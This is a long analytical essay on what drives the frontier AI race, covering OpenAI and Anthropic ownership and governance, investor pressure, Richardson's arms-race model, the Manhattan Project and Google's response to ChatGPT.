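OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. Later investors wanted the cap removed and made some of their money conditional on that. Those who provided $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to provide $30 billion of a $40 billion round, but could reduce its share to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025.

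This is the clearest case of dependence on investors, because it involved billions of dollars and a deadline. However, the known conditions concerned who would own the profits, and none set a pace for developing or releasing models. They may have affected the pace indirectly. An investor with capped returns gains nothing from success beyond the cap, so one with ordinary shares has more reason to support a risky attempt to dominate the market.

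The investors did not get everything they might have wanted. OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's control but dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Stokel-Walker reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Microsoft, whose consent OpenAI also needed, ended up with about 27 percent and a promise that OpenAI would buy $250 billion of its cloud services, which added to OpenAI's fixed costs.

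The power to stop a release may go unused. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement was stronger than earlier proposals. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and she thought it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Before OpenAI delayed its flotation, a critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if the company tried to modify the agreement should its structure make selling shares difficult.

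### Who can give orders at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders took more care to keep investors from controlling the company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes five main classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
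| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None in most matters | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the company wanted a structure that would commit it to safety while allowing investors to profit. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. They elect four of its seven directors. The other three are elected in a general vote, in which the founders have a majority. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the stock and Google 13.4 percent, but neither can vote on general matters.

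Investors had more formal power before the flotation. In October, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), described a board with one director elected by holders of preferred shares, the kind that venture investors usually buy. With their majority, the founders now decide all three seats that the trust does not fill. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites two people who said that the founders' extra votes were meant to protect them from outside shareholders. The founders evidently expected pressure. If they have blocked it, control by outside investors can't explain Anthropic's decisions.

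Fortune reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look more like a good governance body than an AI safety body, and he concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Founders and employees also own a lot of stock, so they may want growth for the same reasons as outside investors.

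An outside investor who wanted more caution would have trouble enforcing the trust's terms. An investor or group must hold at least 10 percent of a defined pool of voting shares for a year before it can sue to enforce them (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*).

### Safety and profit in the prospectus

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision about this balance, unless no sensible person would approve of it. Directors may therefore choose safety over profit, but the law rarely forces them to. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue over the balance.

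The legal form matters most when a company is for sale. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Twitter's directors would have had to accept Elon Musk's high offer even if they distrusted him, whereas a public benefit corporation could have considered other factors. Directors of any company have more freedom in ordinary decisions, such as when to release a model. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

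Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that this could happen. Sharma reports that the company decides on development and deployment case by case and may delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and another officer make the final decision. The board and the trust must also approve if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models have already created most of the risk.

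Other parts of the prospectus suggest that Anthropic will move quickly. According to Mills, Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends largely on having the best models and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay for safety and expects to lose to rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI. He also concludes that the company will not slow down alone.

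Prospectuses are weak evidence of what a company intends, because lawyers include every plausible risk to protect the company from lawsuits. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's filing. The warnings still make it harder for shareholders to complain later that they never agreed to delays.

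### What the flotation changed

Anthropic's public offering made it less dependent on investors. According to Anthropic (2026), the offering raised $93.5 billion before fees, of which the company received $91.6 billion. It raised another $26 billion by selling Class N shares to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners, most of which already supplied it with chips or computing capacity.

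Some of that money had previously been conditional. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as its chips reached milestones, and it paid half at once. Google paid about $10 billion, which cut its remaining conditional financing from $20 billion to $10 billion. As Zinner points out, suppliers still have contractual rights over later payments and unpaid rent, but that doesn't show that anyone has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

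Sharma suggests that before launching a model, any AI company should work out what a 90-day delay would cost, to see whether it can afford to use its own safeguards. Anthropic's contracts for computing power require it to pay about $17 billion in an average 90 days over the coming year. Its cash before the flotation plus the proceeds is about $248 billion, so it could make those payments even if it earned nothing for 90 days, and a delayed launch would not stop customers from paying for existing models.

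Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models within days of receiving this money. We would expect this order of events if the company had previously needed investors too much to risk a pause. But the timing could be a coincidence, since the company may have paused because of what it had just learned about its models.

Public shareholders cannot ask for their money back, but they can sell their shares. A falling share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and would reduce the value of its employees' stock. Managers may therefore anticipate what shareholders want, even when the company has plenty of cash and the founders have most of the votes.

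### Do shareholders make companies less patient?

Research on other industries suggests that public shareholders may reduce long-term investment. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), and about 80 percent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist compared American public companies with similar private ones. The public companies invested less and responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news.

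Erik Gilje and Jérôme Taillard studied more than 70,000 natural gas drilling projects in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (2016). When opportunities improved, private companies drilled more low-cost wells but sold new projects that needed a lot of capital to public companies, which could raise money more easily.

Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) is closer to Anthropic's situation. Bernstein compared companies that went public with companies that filed to do so but withdrew, using stock market movements after the filing to isolate the effect of going public. Those that went public produced about as many patents as before, but other inventors cited the patents less, and many skilled inventors left. The companies made up for some of this by buying technology from others.

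A rising market can also encourage companies to invest too much. In *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment* (2009), Christopher Polk and Paola Sapienza found that companies invested more when their shares seemed overpriced, and that the effect was stronger when shareholders tended to hold their shares briefly. Here too, managers anticipate investors' reactions and spend on whatever the market currently rewards.

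Data centres resemble the expensive gas wells, so raising money on the stock market will probably help AI companies build more data centres. Safety research is more like the spending that executives said they would cut, because its benefits are slow and hard for shareholders to see. Public shareholders might therefore make a company both faster and less careful. But none of these studies covers a frontier AI company, and in most of the companies they examined, the founders did not have a guaranteed majority of the votes.

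### Investors who want less and founders who want more

Some investors want AI companies to spend less. Some of Meta's shareholders, for example, have objected to its spending. But investors who want lower spending don't necessarily want more caution. They may want a company to build fewer data centres and employ fewer safety researchers while still releasing its next model on time.

Investors may also penalize a company for being cautious. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's legal duty to balance profit against other interests could lead some investors to value its stock less. Anthropic still raised a record amount, so any such discount did not prevent it from finding buyers. Its founders also kept most of the votes, and investors who were desperate to own part of the company were in a poor position to demand control of it.

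A more serious objection is that the founders sought the money themselves. OpenAI's leaders were already seeking billions of dollars in 2017, before they had investors to satisfy. Anthropic orders computing capacity well before it expects to use it. No investor forced the founders to choose a plan that only rapid growth could pay for. On this view, the plan came from the founders' ambition or beliefs, and investors then funded it.

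Founders' ambition explains well how the obligations began, but the obligations can continue without it. Someone who chooses to take out a huge mortgage may later be unable to take a lower-paid job. If a more cautious person took over Anthropic tomorrow, they would inherit the same $900 billion of commitments. A different chief executive could have chosen a cheaper plan in 2017. Doing so would be much harder by 2026, though a company with Anthropic's cash could still afford to slow down for a while.

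### A trap among investors

Investors face competition too. A fund manager who refused to buy AI shares because of the danger would earn lower returns than other managers whenever those shares rose, and clients might move their money. The AI company would still sell the shares to someone else. If every investor would prefer slower development, but each funds the race because the others will, investors are in the same kind of structural trap as the companies they fund.

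If investors push companies to race because they face competition themselves, the investor explanation is a version of the structural one. Replacing SoftBank or Google with another investor would change little, because the new investor would face the same competition. One fund's promise to be patient would not help much either. Slowing the race would take an agreement among nearly all investors, or a rule that slowed every company they could fund.

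Investor pressure remains a separate explanation from the structural trap if some investors prefer the race. Suppose a chip maker receives 30 from each company that builds AI successfully and loses 900 in a disaster, and the risk of disaster is 5 percent however many companies build. If both companies build, the chip maker's expected gain is 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 900 = 12, compared with nothing if both hold back. It therefore prefers the race, even if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma and would welcome an agreement to hold back. Ordinary shareholders may also give little weight to a disaster that mostly hurts other people, because they can lose no more money than they invested.

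They also remain separate if investors are few enough to act together. Google competes with Anthropic and owns part of it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate backer, has bought Anthropic shares too. In the two-company model with *W* = 100 and *L* = −100, an investor with half of each company gains nothing when one beats the other, and still loses in a disaster. Such an investor should prefer mutual restraint and might have enough influence over both companies to encourage it. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, 2018) found a similar effect among airlines, which charged higher fares on routes where the same investors owned more of the competing carriers.

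For competition among investors to affect a company's behavior, it also has to influence the people who run the company. It can easily do so when the company needs another funding round next year. It has much less effect on founders who hold most of the votes and whose company has enough cash to last several years, unless they care about the share price themselves.

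## How the four causes combine

If competition, ambition, belief and investors all contribute to the race, their shares of it won't add up to 100 percent, because the causes affect one another. A founder's drive gives rivals something to react to, and their reaction gives the founder a reason to go faster still. The shares would add up if the causes worked separately, like two taps filling the same bath. Scholars of arms races between countries spent decades on a similar problem, and their work shows why there is no single answer to how much each cause explains.

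### Three explanations of arms races

In 1987 the political scientist Barry Buzan sorted explanations of arms races into three models. *Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Dynamics'* (Shkurti Özdemir, 2024) applies them to the military use of AI by the United States and China.

In the action-reaction model, countries arm because their rivals threaten them. In the domestic structure model, the pressure comes from inside each country, where military laboratories, weapons manufacturers and politicians have their own reasons to keep producing weapons. In the technological imperative model, technology, much of it civilian, keeps advancing, so a country that stands still will end up with outdated weapons. Buzan saw this last model as the setting in which the other two operate and thought all three were complementary.

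Action-reaction resembles the structural account of the AI race. Ambition, ideology and investor pressure are closer to domestic structure, because they could drive a company even if it had no rivals. None of the four accounts matches the technological imperative exactly, although people who say AI is coming anyway appeal to something like it.

Shkurti Özdemir found evidence of both external threats and internal motives, but concluded that the technological imperative was the main force behind the military rivalry between the US and China. This doesn't carry over easily to the companies. An army can treat AI progress as something that happens elsewhere and that it must keep up with. But frontier models improve largely because frontier companies pay to improve them, so explaining the companies' race by this progress would be circular. Some of the momentum does come from outside any one company,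 since published research and better chips make the next model easier for everyone to build. But the technological imperative is easy to overstate. A reviewer of Buzan and Herring's *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics* (1998) found technological determinism in Buzan's earlier book and noted that he and Herring were trying to avoid it.

### Which model fitted the Cold War?

Much of the argument about the Cold War was between the first two models. In the 1980s the American senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield compared the arms race to Newton's third law, which says that every action has an equal and opposite reaction. If they were right, American restraint should have led to Soviet restraint.

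Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, argues that the US-Soviet arms race didn't follow an action-reaction pattern. Supporters of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences expected it to remove the Soviet Union's reason to build more offensive missiles. David Trachtenberg, speaking at the same symposium as Payne, said that the greatest increase in Soviet offensive capability came after the treaty. He also cited Harold Brown, a former defence secretary, who said "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build", and a 1972 study for the RAND Corporation in which Andrew Marshall found "no clear-cut, well-documented rapid action-reaction cycle".

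Payne and Trachtenberg are both former Pentagon officials, and they were defending American nuclear programmes against critics. Payne also says that these programmes were reactions to what opponents had built. If so, he is describing an action-reaction process in which only one side reacted. That is possible, since rivals need not respond to each other equally strongly, but it is a narrower claim than saying the whole model is wrong.

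One detail of his case points to yet another cause. According to Payne, Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet general involved in arms control, said that the treaty freed resources for the next generation of Soviet missiles.

Americans certainly reacted at times, though not always to something real. In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and pushed for a rapid build-up. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) cites a 1961 intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union had four missiles, compared with about forty in the United States.

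### Richardson's equation

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, had already found a way to put reaction and internal drives into the same model. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews what later researchers made of it. If *x* is one side's level of arms and *y* is its rival's, then

change in *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*.

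The number *k* measures how strongly the first side reacts to its rival. The number *a* measures what Richardson called fatigue, the restraint that grows with the side's own arms because they cost money. The last term, *g*, is what he called grievance, a constant push that does not depend on how many arms the rival has. A second equation of the same form describes the rival.

Suppose the two sides are AI companies, *x* and *y* are the effort each puts into building more capable models, and both have *k* = 0.6, *a* = 1 and *g* = 10. If they start from zero and adjust once a year, each company's effort reaches 10 after one year, 16 after two and 19.6 after three. The increases keep shrinking, and effort levels off at 25, where reaction adds 15 a year, the company's own drive adds 10, and restraint subtracts 25.

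For two equal sides, the steady level is always

*x* = *g*/(*a* − *k*),

provided that *a* is larger than *k*. If *k* is larger, each side's reaction outweighs its restraint and effort grows exponentially. The table shows what happens to the steady level when one or two of the numbers change for both companies.

| Case | *k* | *a* | *g* | Steady effort | Compared with 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
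| Starting point | 0.6 | 1 | 10 | 25 | – |
| No reaction to the rival | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 60% lower |
| No inner drive | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% lower |
| Cheaper capital | 0.6 | 0.8 | 10 | 50 | 100% higher |
| Cheaper capital and no reaction | 0 | 0.8 | 10 | 12.5 | 50% lower |

Removing the reaction cuts effort by 60 percent, and removing the drive cuts it by 100 percent. These figures add up to 160 percent, so they can't be shares of a whole. The 60 percent of effort that needs both causes is counted twice, because removing either one eliminates it. Similarly, the walls of a stone church make a singer louder, but there would be no sound without her, so it makes little sense to ask what fraction of the sound comes from the walls.

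We can force the shares to add up, but which cause gets the larger share depends on the method. One method counts only the upward pressure on each company at the steady level, where reaction supplies 15 units (60 percent) and drive supplies 10 (40 percent). But if the rival had no drive of its own, there would be no effort for the company to react to. Another method introduces the causes one at a time. If drive comes first, it adds 10 units and reaction then adds 15. If reaction comes first, it adds nothing and drive then adds 25. Averaging over the two orders, a method game theorists call the Shapley value, gives drive 70 percent and reaction 30 percent.

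The effect of cheaper capital also depends on the other causes. Lowering *a* from 1 to 0.8 raises effort by only 25 percent, from 10 to 12.5, when the companies ignore each other, but doubles it when they react to each other. An economist could therefore correctly conclude that investors hardly matter or that they matter enormously, depending on whether the company studied had a close competitor.

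We can, however, calculate how much effort would change if one factor changed by a definite amount. Suppose one company replaces its founder with the next most likely executive, who is slightly less driven, so the company's *g* falls from 10 to 8. Its effort falls from 25 to about 21.9, and its rival's falls to about 23.1. The company's drive fell by 20 percent but its effort fell by only 12.5 percent, because it still has a rival to keep up with. This example applies the stricter substitution test, which gives a much smaller effect than setting *g* to zero.

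### Where the four accounts fit

The structural account corresponds mainly to *k*, because it attributes racing to what rivals do. Anthropic described this kind of reaction when it cited its competitors in giving up its unilateral commitment to pause. But a large *k* doesn't show that a company is trapped, because a founder who can't bear to come second would also react strongly to a rival, and might turn down an agreement that slowed both. The equation contains no preferences, so it can't distinguish a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt from a deadlock.

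Ambition and belief belong mainly in *g*, but each is partly in *k* as well. People can want to build powerful AI even without rivals, but their desire to build it first depends on how close rivals are. The belief that delay causes deaths belongs in *g*, while the belief that a careful company must stay ahead of a careless one belongs in *k*, because a company that holds it would relax if the careless one fell behind. A long-standing grudge, such as Elon Musk's quarrel with Larry Page, is harder to classify. It would count as a grievance in Richardson's sense, and so as part of *g*, even though it depends on a rival.

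Ordinary commercial motives are also part of *g*, because a company with no competitors would still build AI if customers would pay for it. Bringing *g* down to zero would require removing the believers and the customers as well as the ambitious founders, so the zero in the table doesn't mean that removing the founders alone would end the race. The zero is also consistent with the structural account, which has always assumed that there is a prize worth having.

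Investors are the hardest to place. They lower *a* if they supply money cheaply, raise *g* if they insist on growth whatever other companies are doing, and raise *k* if they sell their shares when a new model falls short of the competition. Contracts for computing power are a cost, but they probably lower *a* for as long as they last, because the payments are fixed and slowing down therefore saves a company less money.

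Some parts of the AI race don't fit the equation. It has a single number for effort, so it can't represent a company that builds quickly but tests carefully. It also assumes that restraint grows steadily with effort, but AI systems now help to build their successors, which could make each further step cheaper instead of more expensive. Smith describes an argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that military technologies with increasing returns should lead researchers to abandon Richardson's approach. Such technologies could produce more than one steady level of arms, and arms control might then move both sides from a high level to a low one.

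Evidence that the equation describes real arms races is weak. Richardson tested it on military spending before the First World War, which grew roughly exponentially between 1908 and 1914. Smith points out that spending would grow in the same way if each country were responding only to internal pressures, or if both were responding to a third country. Most reviews of the later research found little evidence of stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to be an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear powers.

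Rapid growth in spending by several AI companies at once is therefore poor evidence that they are reacting to each other. The numbers in the table are invented, and nobody has measured *k* for OpenAI. Richardson wrote that the equation described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". It is still useful for checking an argument about causes, which only requires it to be roughly right about how they interact.

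### The Manhattan Project after Germany gave up

The American project to build an atomic bomb began largely as a reaction to Germany. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, most of the scientists who pushed for it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme, because his advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years and come too late to affect the war. German physicists continued their research, but Germany never built up an industrial effort like the American one, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*.

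The Americans learned this slowly. They sent the Alsos Mission into Europe to find out how far the Germans had got, and in November 1944 it captured documents in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, calling them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons. The first American test was still eight months away, but the project continued, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

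Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, did leave. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he said that fear of the Germans was his only reason for working on the bomb. He asked to leave towards the end of 1944, when it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once the German bomb was no longer a threat.

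Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also given Germany as their main motive. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his essay about leaving, Rotblat recalled that the reason they gave most often for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that leaving would hurt their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, seems to have had another rival in mind. Rotblat remembered him saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

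Rotblat wrote this some forty years later and based it on conversations rather than a survey. The case also doesn't cleanly show what happens when a rival disappears. The United States was still at war with Japan, so nobody would have expected Groves to close the project as soon as Germany dropped out. But Japan was not close to building a bomb, and the scientists' curiosity and career concerns had nothing to do with any enemy. Many of the scientists joined in reaction to Germany but stayed for other reasons.

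AI companies may have gone through a similar change. OpenAI began partly as a reaction to Google. If Google gave up AI tomorrow, OpenAI would still have other competitors, large bills for computing power and thousands of employees whose careers depend on better models. Fear of Google may therefore make very little difference now, even if it was essential in 2015.

### How one cause produces another

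Richardson's equation treats *k*, *a* and *g* as fixed. Over several years, though, each of the four causes can strengthen the others.

Competition affects who ends up in charge. Suppose ten founders start AI companies, and five score 10 for ambition while the other five score 4. If the more ambitious founders run the five fastest companies, and investors later give more money only to those, the average score among the survivors rises from 7 to 10, although no founder has become more ambitious. A journalist who interviewed the survivors might reasonably conclude that their ambition had caused the race. Competition can also lead reluctant executives who are already in charge to decide that they should race. The two processes look much the same from outside, but only in the second have the leaders changed their minds.

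Ambition also creates competition, because ambitious people found companies. In the example with *k* = 0.6 and *a* = 1, two companies settle at 25. If a third joins and each company reacts to both of the others, the combined reaction is 1.2, which exceeds the restraint of 1, so there is no steady level. Smith notes that three countries can likewise be unstable together even when each pair is stable on its own. But if each company reacts only to whichever rival is ahead, three equal companies still settle at 25.

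Belief in AI's potential helps companies raise money. Investors disagree about what AI will be worth, and those who expect it to transform the whole economy will pay more for a share of an AI company than those who expect a useful product. The most optimistic investors therefore tend to end up owning the company, which can raise money more cheaply than the average investor's opinion would justify. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early backer, through a singularity conference, and they might have struggled to find early funding anywhere else.

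Investors then reward the belief. A founder who has raised billions can hire researchers, publish essays and lobby governments, while someone who thought the idea was premature has no company through which to do the same. New employees receive shares whose value depends on the belief being true. A rising share price can also look like evidence for the belief, even when the price rose mainly because more believers were buying. Each funding round makes the next one easier, until the models disappoint people or the money runs out.

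Fear of a rival can sustain itself in the same way, as in the story about China's plans, but the loop between belief and capital could occur even at a company with no competitors. Competition strengthens the loop, because an investor who waits for better evidence may have to pay much more for the shares.

When one cause has produced another, the size of its effect depends on when we imagine removing it. Suppose a company had a drive of 6 before it had any rivals, and years of competition raised this to 10 by changing who worked there and what they believed. If the competition ended now, the company's effort would fall from 25 to 10, a cut of 60 percent. If the competition had never begun, its effort would have stayed at 6, which is 76 percent below the current 25. A historian explaining why there is a race should probably use the 76 percent figure, and a regulator deciding what to do about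 it should use the 60 percent figure.

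## Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Most public information about AI companies fits all four accounts. Each predicts that companies will release models quickly, and each can explain why their leaders keep warning about the danger. On the structural account, leaders warn of it because they are frightened and can't stop alone. An ambitious founder might warn of it because talk of enormous danger makes his work sound important. Someone who thinks careful developers must stay ahead will point out what careless ones could do. A company that sells shares has legal reasons to tell investors what could go wrong.

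Release dates are also a poor measure of speed, because a company that releases little may still be racing hard. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that build them, where they can help with research and extend the company's lead. Stix and colleagues expect some companies may even cut back on public releases to gain a competitive advantage.

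A company that releases a model late may also just be having trouble. In July 2026 Google's most powerful new model was months late, and current and former employees partly blamed poor morale, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic held models back that summer. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) suggests they might have feared losing control of the models, or wanted to shut out competitors, cut spending before selling shares, or save scarce computing power.

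### Tests for single cases

Political scientists who study single events, such as the outbreak of a particular war, have a similar problem, because they can't rerun the event or average over hundreds like it. For each piece of evidence, they ask whether an explanation could still be true without it, and whether the evidence would be enough to establish that explanation.

Suppose the police suspect a lodger of stealing a necklace. If he was abroad that night, he didn't do it, but if he was at home, that proves very little. Political scientists call this a hoop test, because an explanation has to get through it to remain possible. Finding the necklace in his suitcase would almost prove his guilt, but not finding it wouldn't clear him, since he could have sold it. This is a smoking-gun test. Sharp footage of the thief's face would convict one suspect and clear the others, but such evidence is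 rare. Most evidence is weaker, like the lodger's debts, which make him slightly more suspicious.

If structural pressure makes a company race, its pace should depend on how close its rivals are. If it would move just as fast with rivals ten years behind as with rivals a month behind, competition could not be driving it. Reacting to rivals doesn't prove that the company is trapped, because a founder who hates losing would react too.

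Minutes showing that directors dropped a planned safety delay because a lender threatened to withhold money would be very strong evidence for the investor account. Companies rarely publish such minutes, so not having seen any is only weak evidence against it. The ambition account would get similarly strong support if a founder turned down an arrangement that met every safety concern he had raised but put someone else in charge. Musk's departure from OpenAI in 2018 comes fairly close, though he also doubted that the company could compete with Google.

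We can use Bayes' theorem to put numbers on the strength of evidence. We start with a probability for each explanation and multiply it by how likely the observation would be if that explanation were true. We then divide each result by the sum of the results, so that the new probabilities add up to 100 percent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each explanation starts with a 25 percent probability. All of a company's rivals then pause, and the company keeps working at the same speed even though it can verify the pause.

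| Account | Starting probability | Chance that the company keeps its speed | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural trap | 25% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 5.9% |
| Ambition | 25% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 29.4% |
| Belief | 25% | 0.6 | 0.150 | 35.3% |
| Investors | 25% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 29.4% |

The probability of the trap explanation falls to about 6 percent, but the other three explanations still have similar probabilities, so we would need different evidence to choose among them. If the company slowed down instead, the probability of the trap explanation would rise only to about 39 percent, because a company with an ambitious founder or demanding investors might have slowed down too. We would learn almost nothing from an ordinary fast release. If the probability of such a release were 0.9 under the trap explanation and 0.95 under each of the others, seeing one would lower the probability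 of the trap explanation from 25 to 24 percent.

The results depend on guessed likelihoods. A company caught in a structural trap might keep its speed for a while because it had already paid for the computing power. If we put the chance of this at 0.3 instead of 0.1, the probability of the trap explanation falls only to about 16 percent. The calculation also assumes that exactly one explanation gives the main cause, which is artificial because competition and ambition can strengthen each other.

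### Six situations

The table below lists the situations in which the explanations disagree most clearly, and what each explanation would predict if its cause were the only one at work.

| Situation | Structural trap | Ambition | Belief | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company has no close rival | Holds back until one appears | Goes fast to make sure of being first | Goes fast, unless its only reason was fear of a rival | Goes at whatever pace protects profits |
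| Shareholders object but can't remove the founder | Follows its rivals, not the share price | Keeps spending | Keeps spending | Cuts back |
| The company has no outside investors | Keeps up with its rivals | Goes fast | Goes fast | Goes more slowly |
| The company has investors but no product | Hurries when rivals advance | Hurries to be first | Keeps to its plan | Soon has to sell something |
| A new leader takes over | Changes little | Changes with the leader's drive | Changes with the leader's convictions | Changes little |
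| All rivals verifiably pause | Slows down | Keeps going in order to win | Keeps going, unless its only reason was fear of a rival | Keeps going until investors accept a delay |

Real examples exist for the first five, although each is less tidy than the table.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had no close rival in chatbots for several years. OpenAI had strong language models by 2020 but didn't yet have a popular product that could threaten Google's search engine.

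Two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, worked on a chatbot called Meena, later renamed LaMDA. They asked the company to give outside researchers access to it, add it to the Google Assistant and release a public demo. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that executives refused several times, saying at least once that the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Sundar Pichai personally asked them to stay but wouldn't promise a release, and they left in late 2021 to start their own company. Google considered releasing a version in May 2022 but again decided against it.

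OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. At a Google staff meeting that December, an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that it had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, Entrepreneur reported.

But the company was already changing course. A panel of senior executives met less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and Pichai declared a "code red". A New York Times article, republished by Khaleej Times, describes internal slides with plans to unveil more than 20 products in 2023, speed up ethical reviews through a "Green Lane" and "recalibrate" how much risk Google was willing to take. Accuracy and safety were still priorities for its search chatbot, but for some other products Google would try to curb hateful or misleading output rather than prevent it.

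Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release, and opened it to the public in March. The Bard team took a week to prepare features that might once have taken a quarter, according to The Information, and legal reviews could start and finish within a day.

Google's response to ChatGPT is some of the best evidence that a rival can make a company less cautious. Google had the same chief executive, and much the same shareholders and technology, in January 2023 as in October 2022. The main difference was ChatGPT. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google had fired for publishing his conversations with LaMDA, predicted the response before Google announced Bard. He said that if another product became a real threat, "they'd just bite the bullet and release LaMDA" (TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*). His prediction is stronger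 evidence than an explanation devised afterwards.

It is less clear why Google had held back. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) describes how the question came up at the antitrust trial over Google's search business. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran search, testified that releasing the technology earlier was "not quite yet responsible" because of errors and toxic output. The Justice Department argued that Google was protecting its monopoly. Each side had a reason to prefer its version. The department, for instance, could win by showing that Google had harmed consumers. Both motives probably mattered, since former employees said that executives worried about Google's reputation and about search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022.

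On either reading, Google would have preferred that nobody release a chatbot. This satisfied the fourth premise of the structural account, that a company would rather have everyone hold back. But OpenAI and Microsoft didn't share this preference. OpenAI had much to gain from a popular product, and Microsoft could use it to challenge Google's much larger search business. So in this episode one company reacted to another, but the two didn't both want to hold back.

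Investor pressure can also explain what happened. Shareholders in a search monopoly should want caution while its profits are safe and speed once a competitor threatens them. Even under this explanation, though, the competitor's arrival set off the change.

The evidence also concerns the release of chatbots more than their development. De Freitas, Shazeer and their colleagues kept giving LaMDA more data and computing power while executives refused to release it, so competition may have affected releases more than research. In a 2025 interview, Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). If he is right, ChatGPT brought the release forward by months rather than years, but he also had reason to understate the delay.

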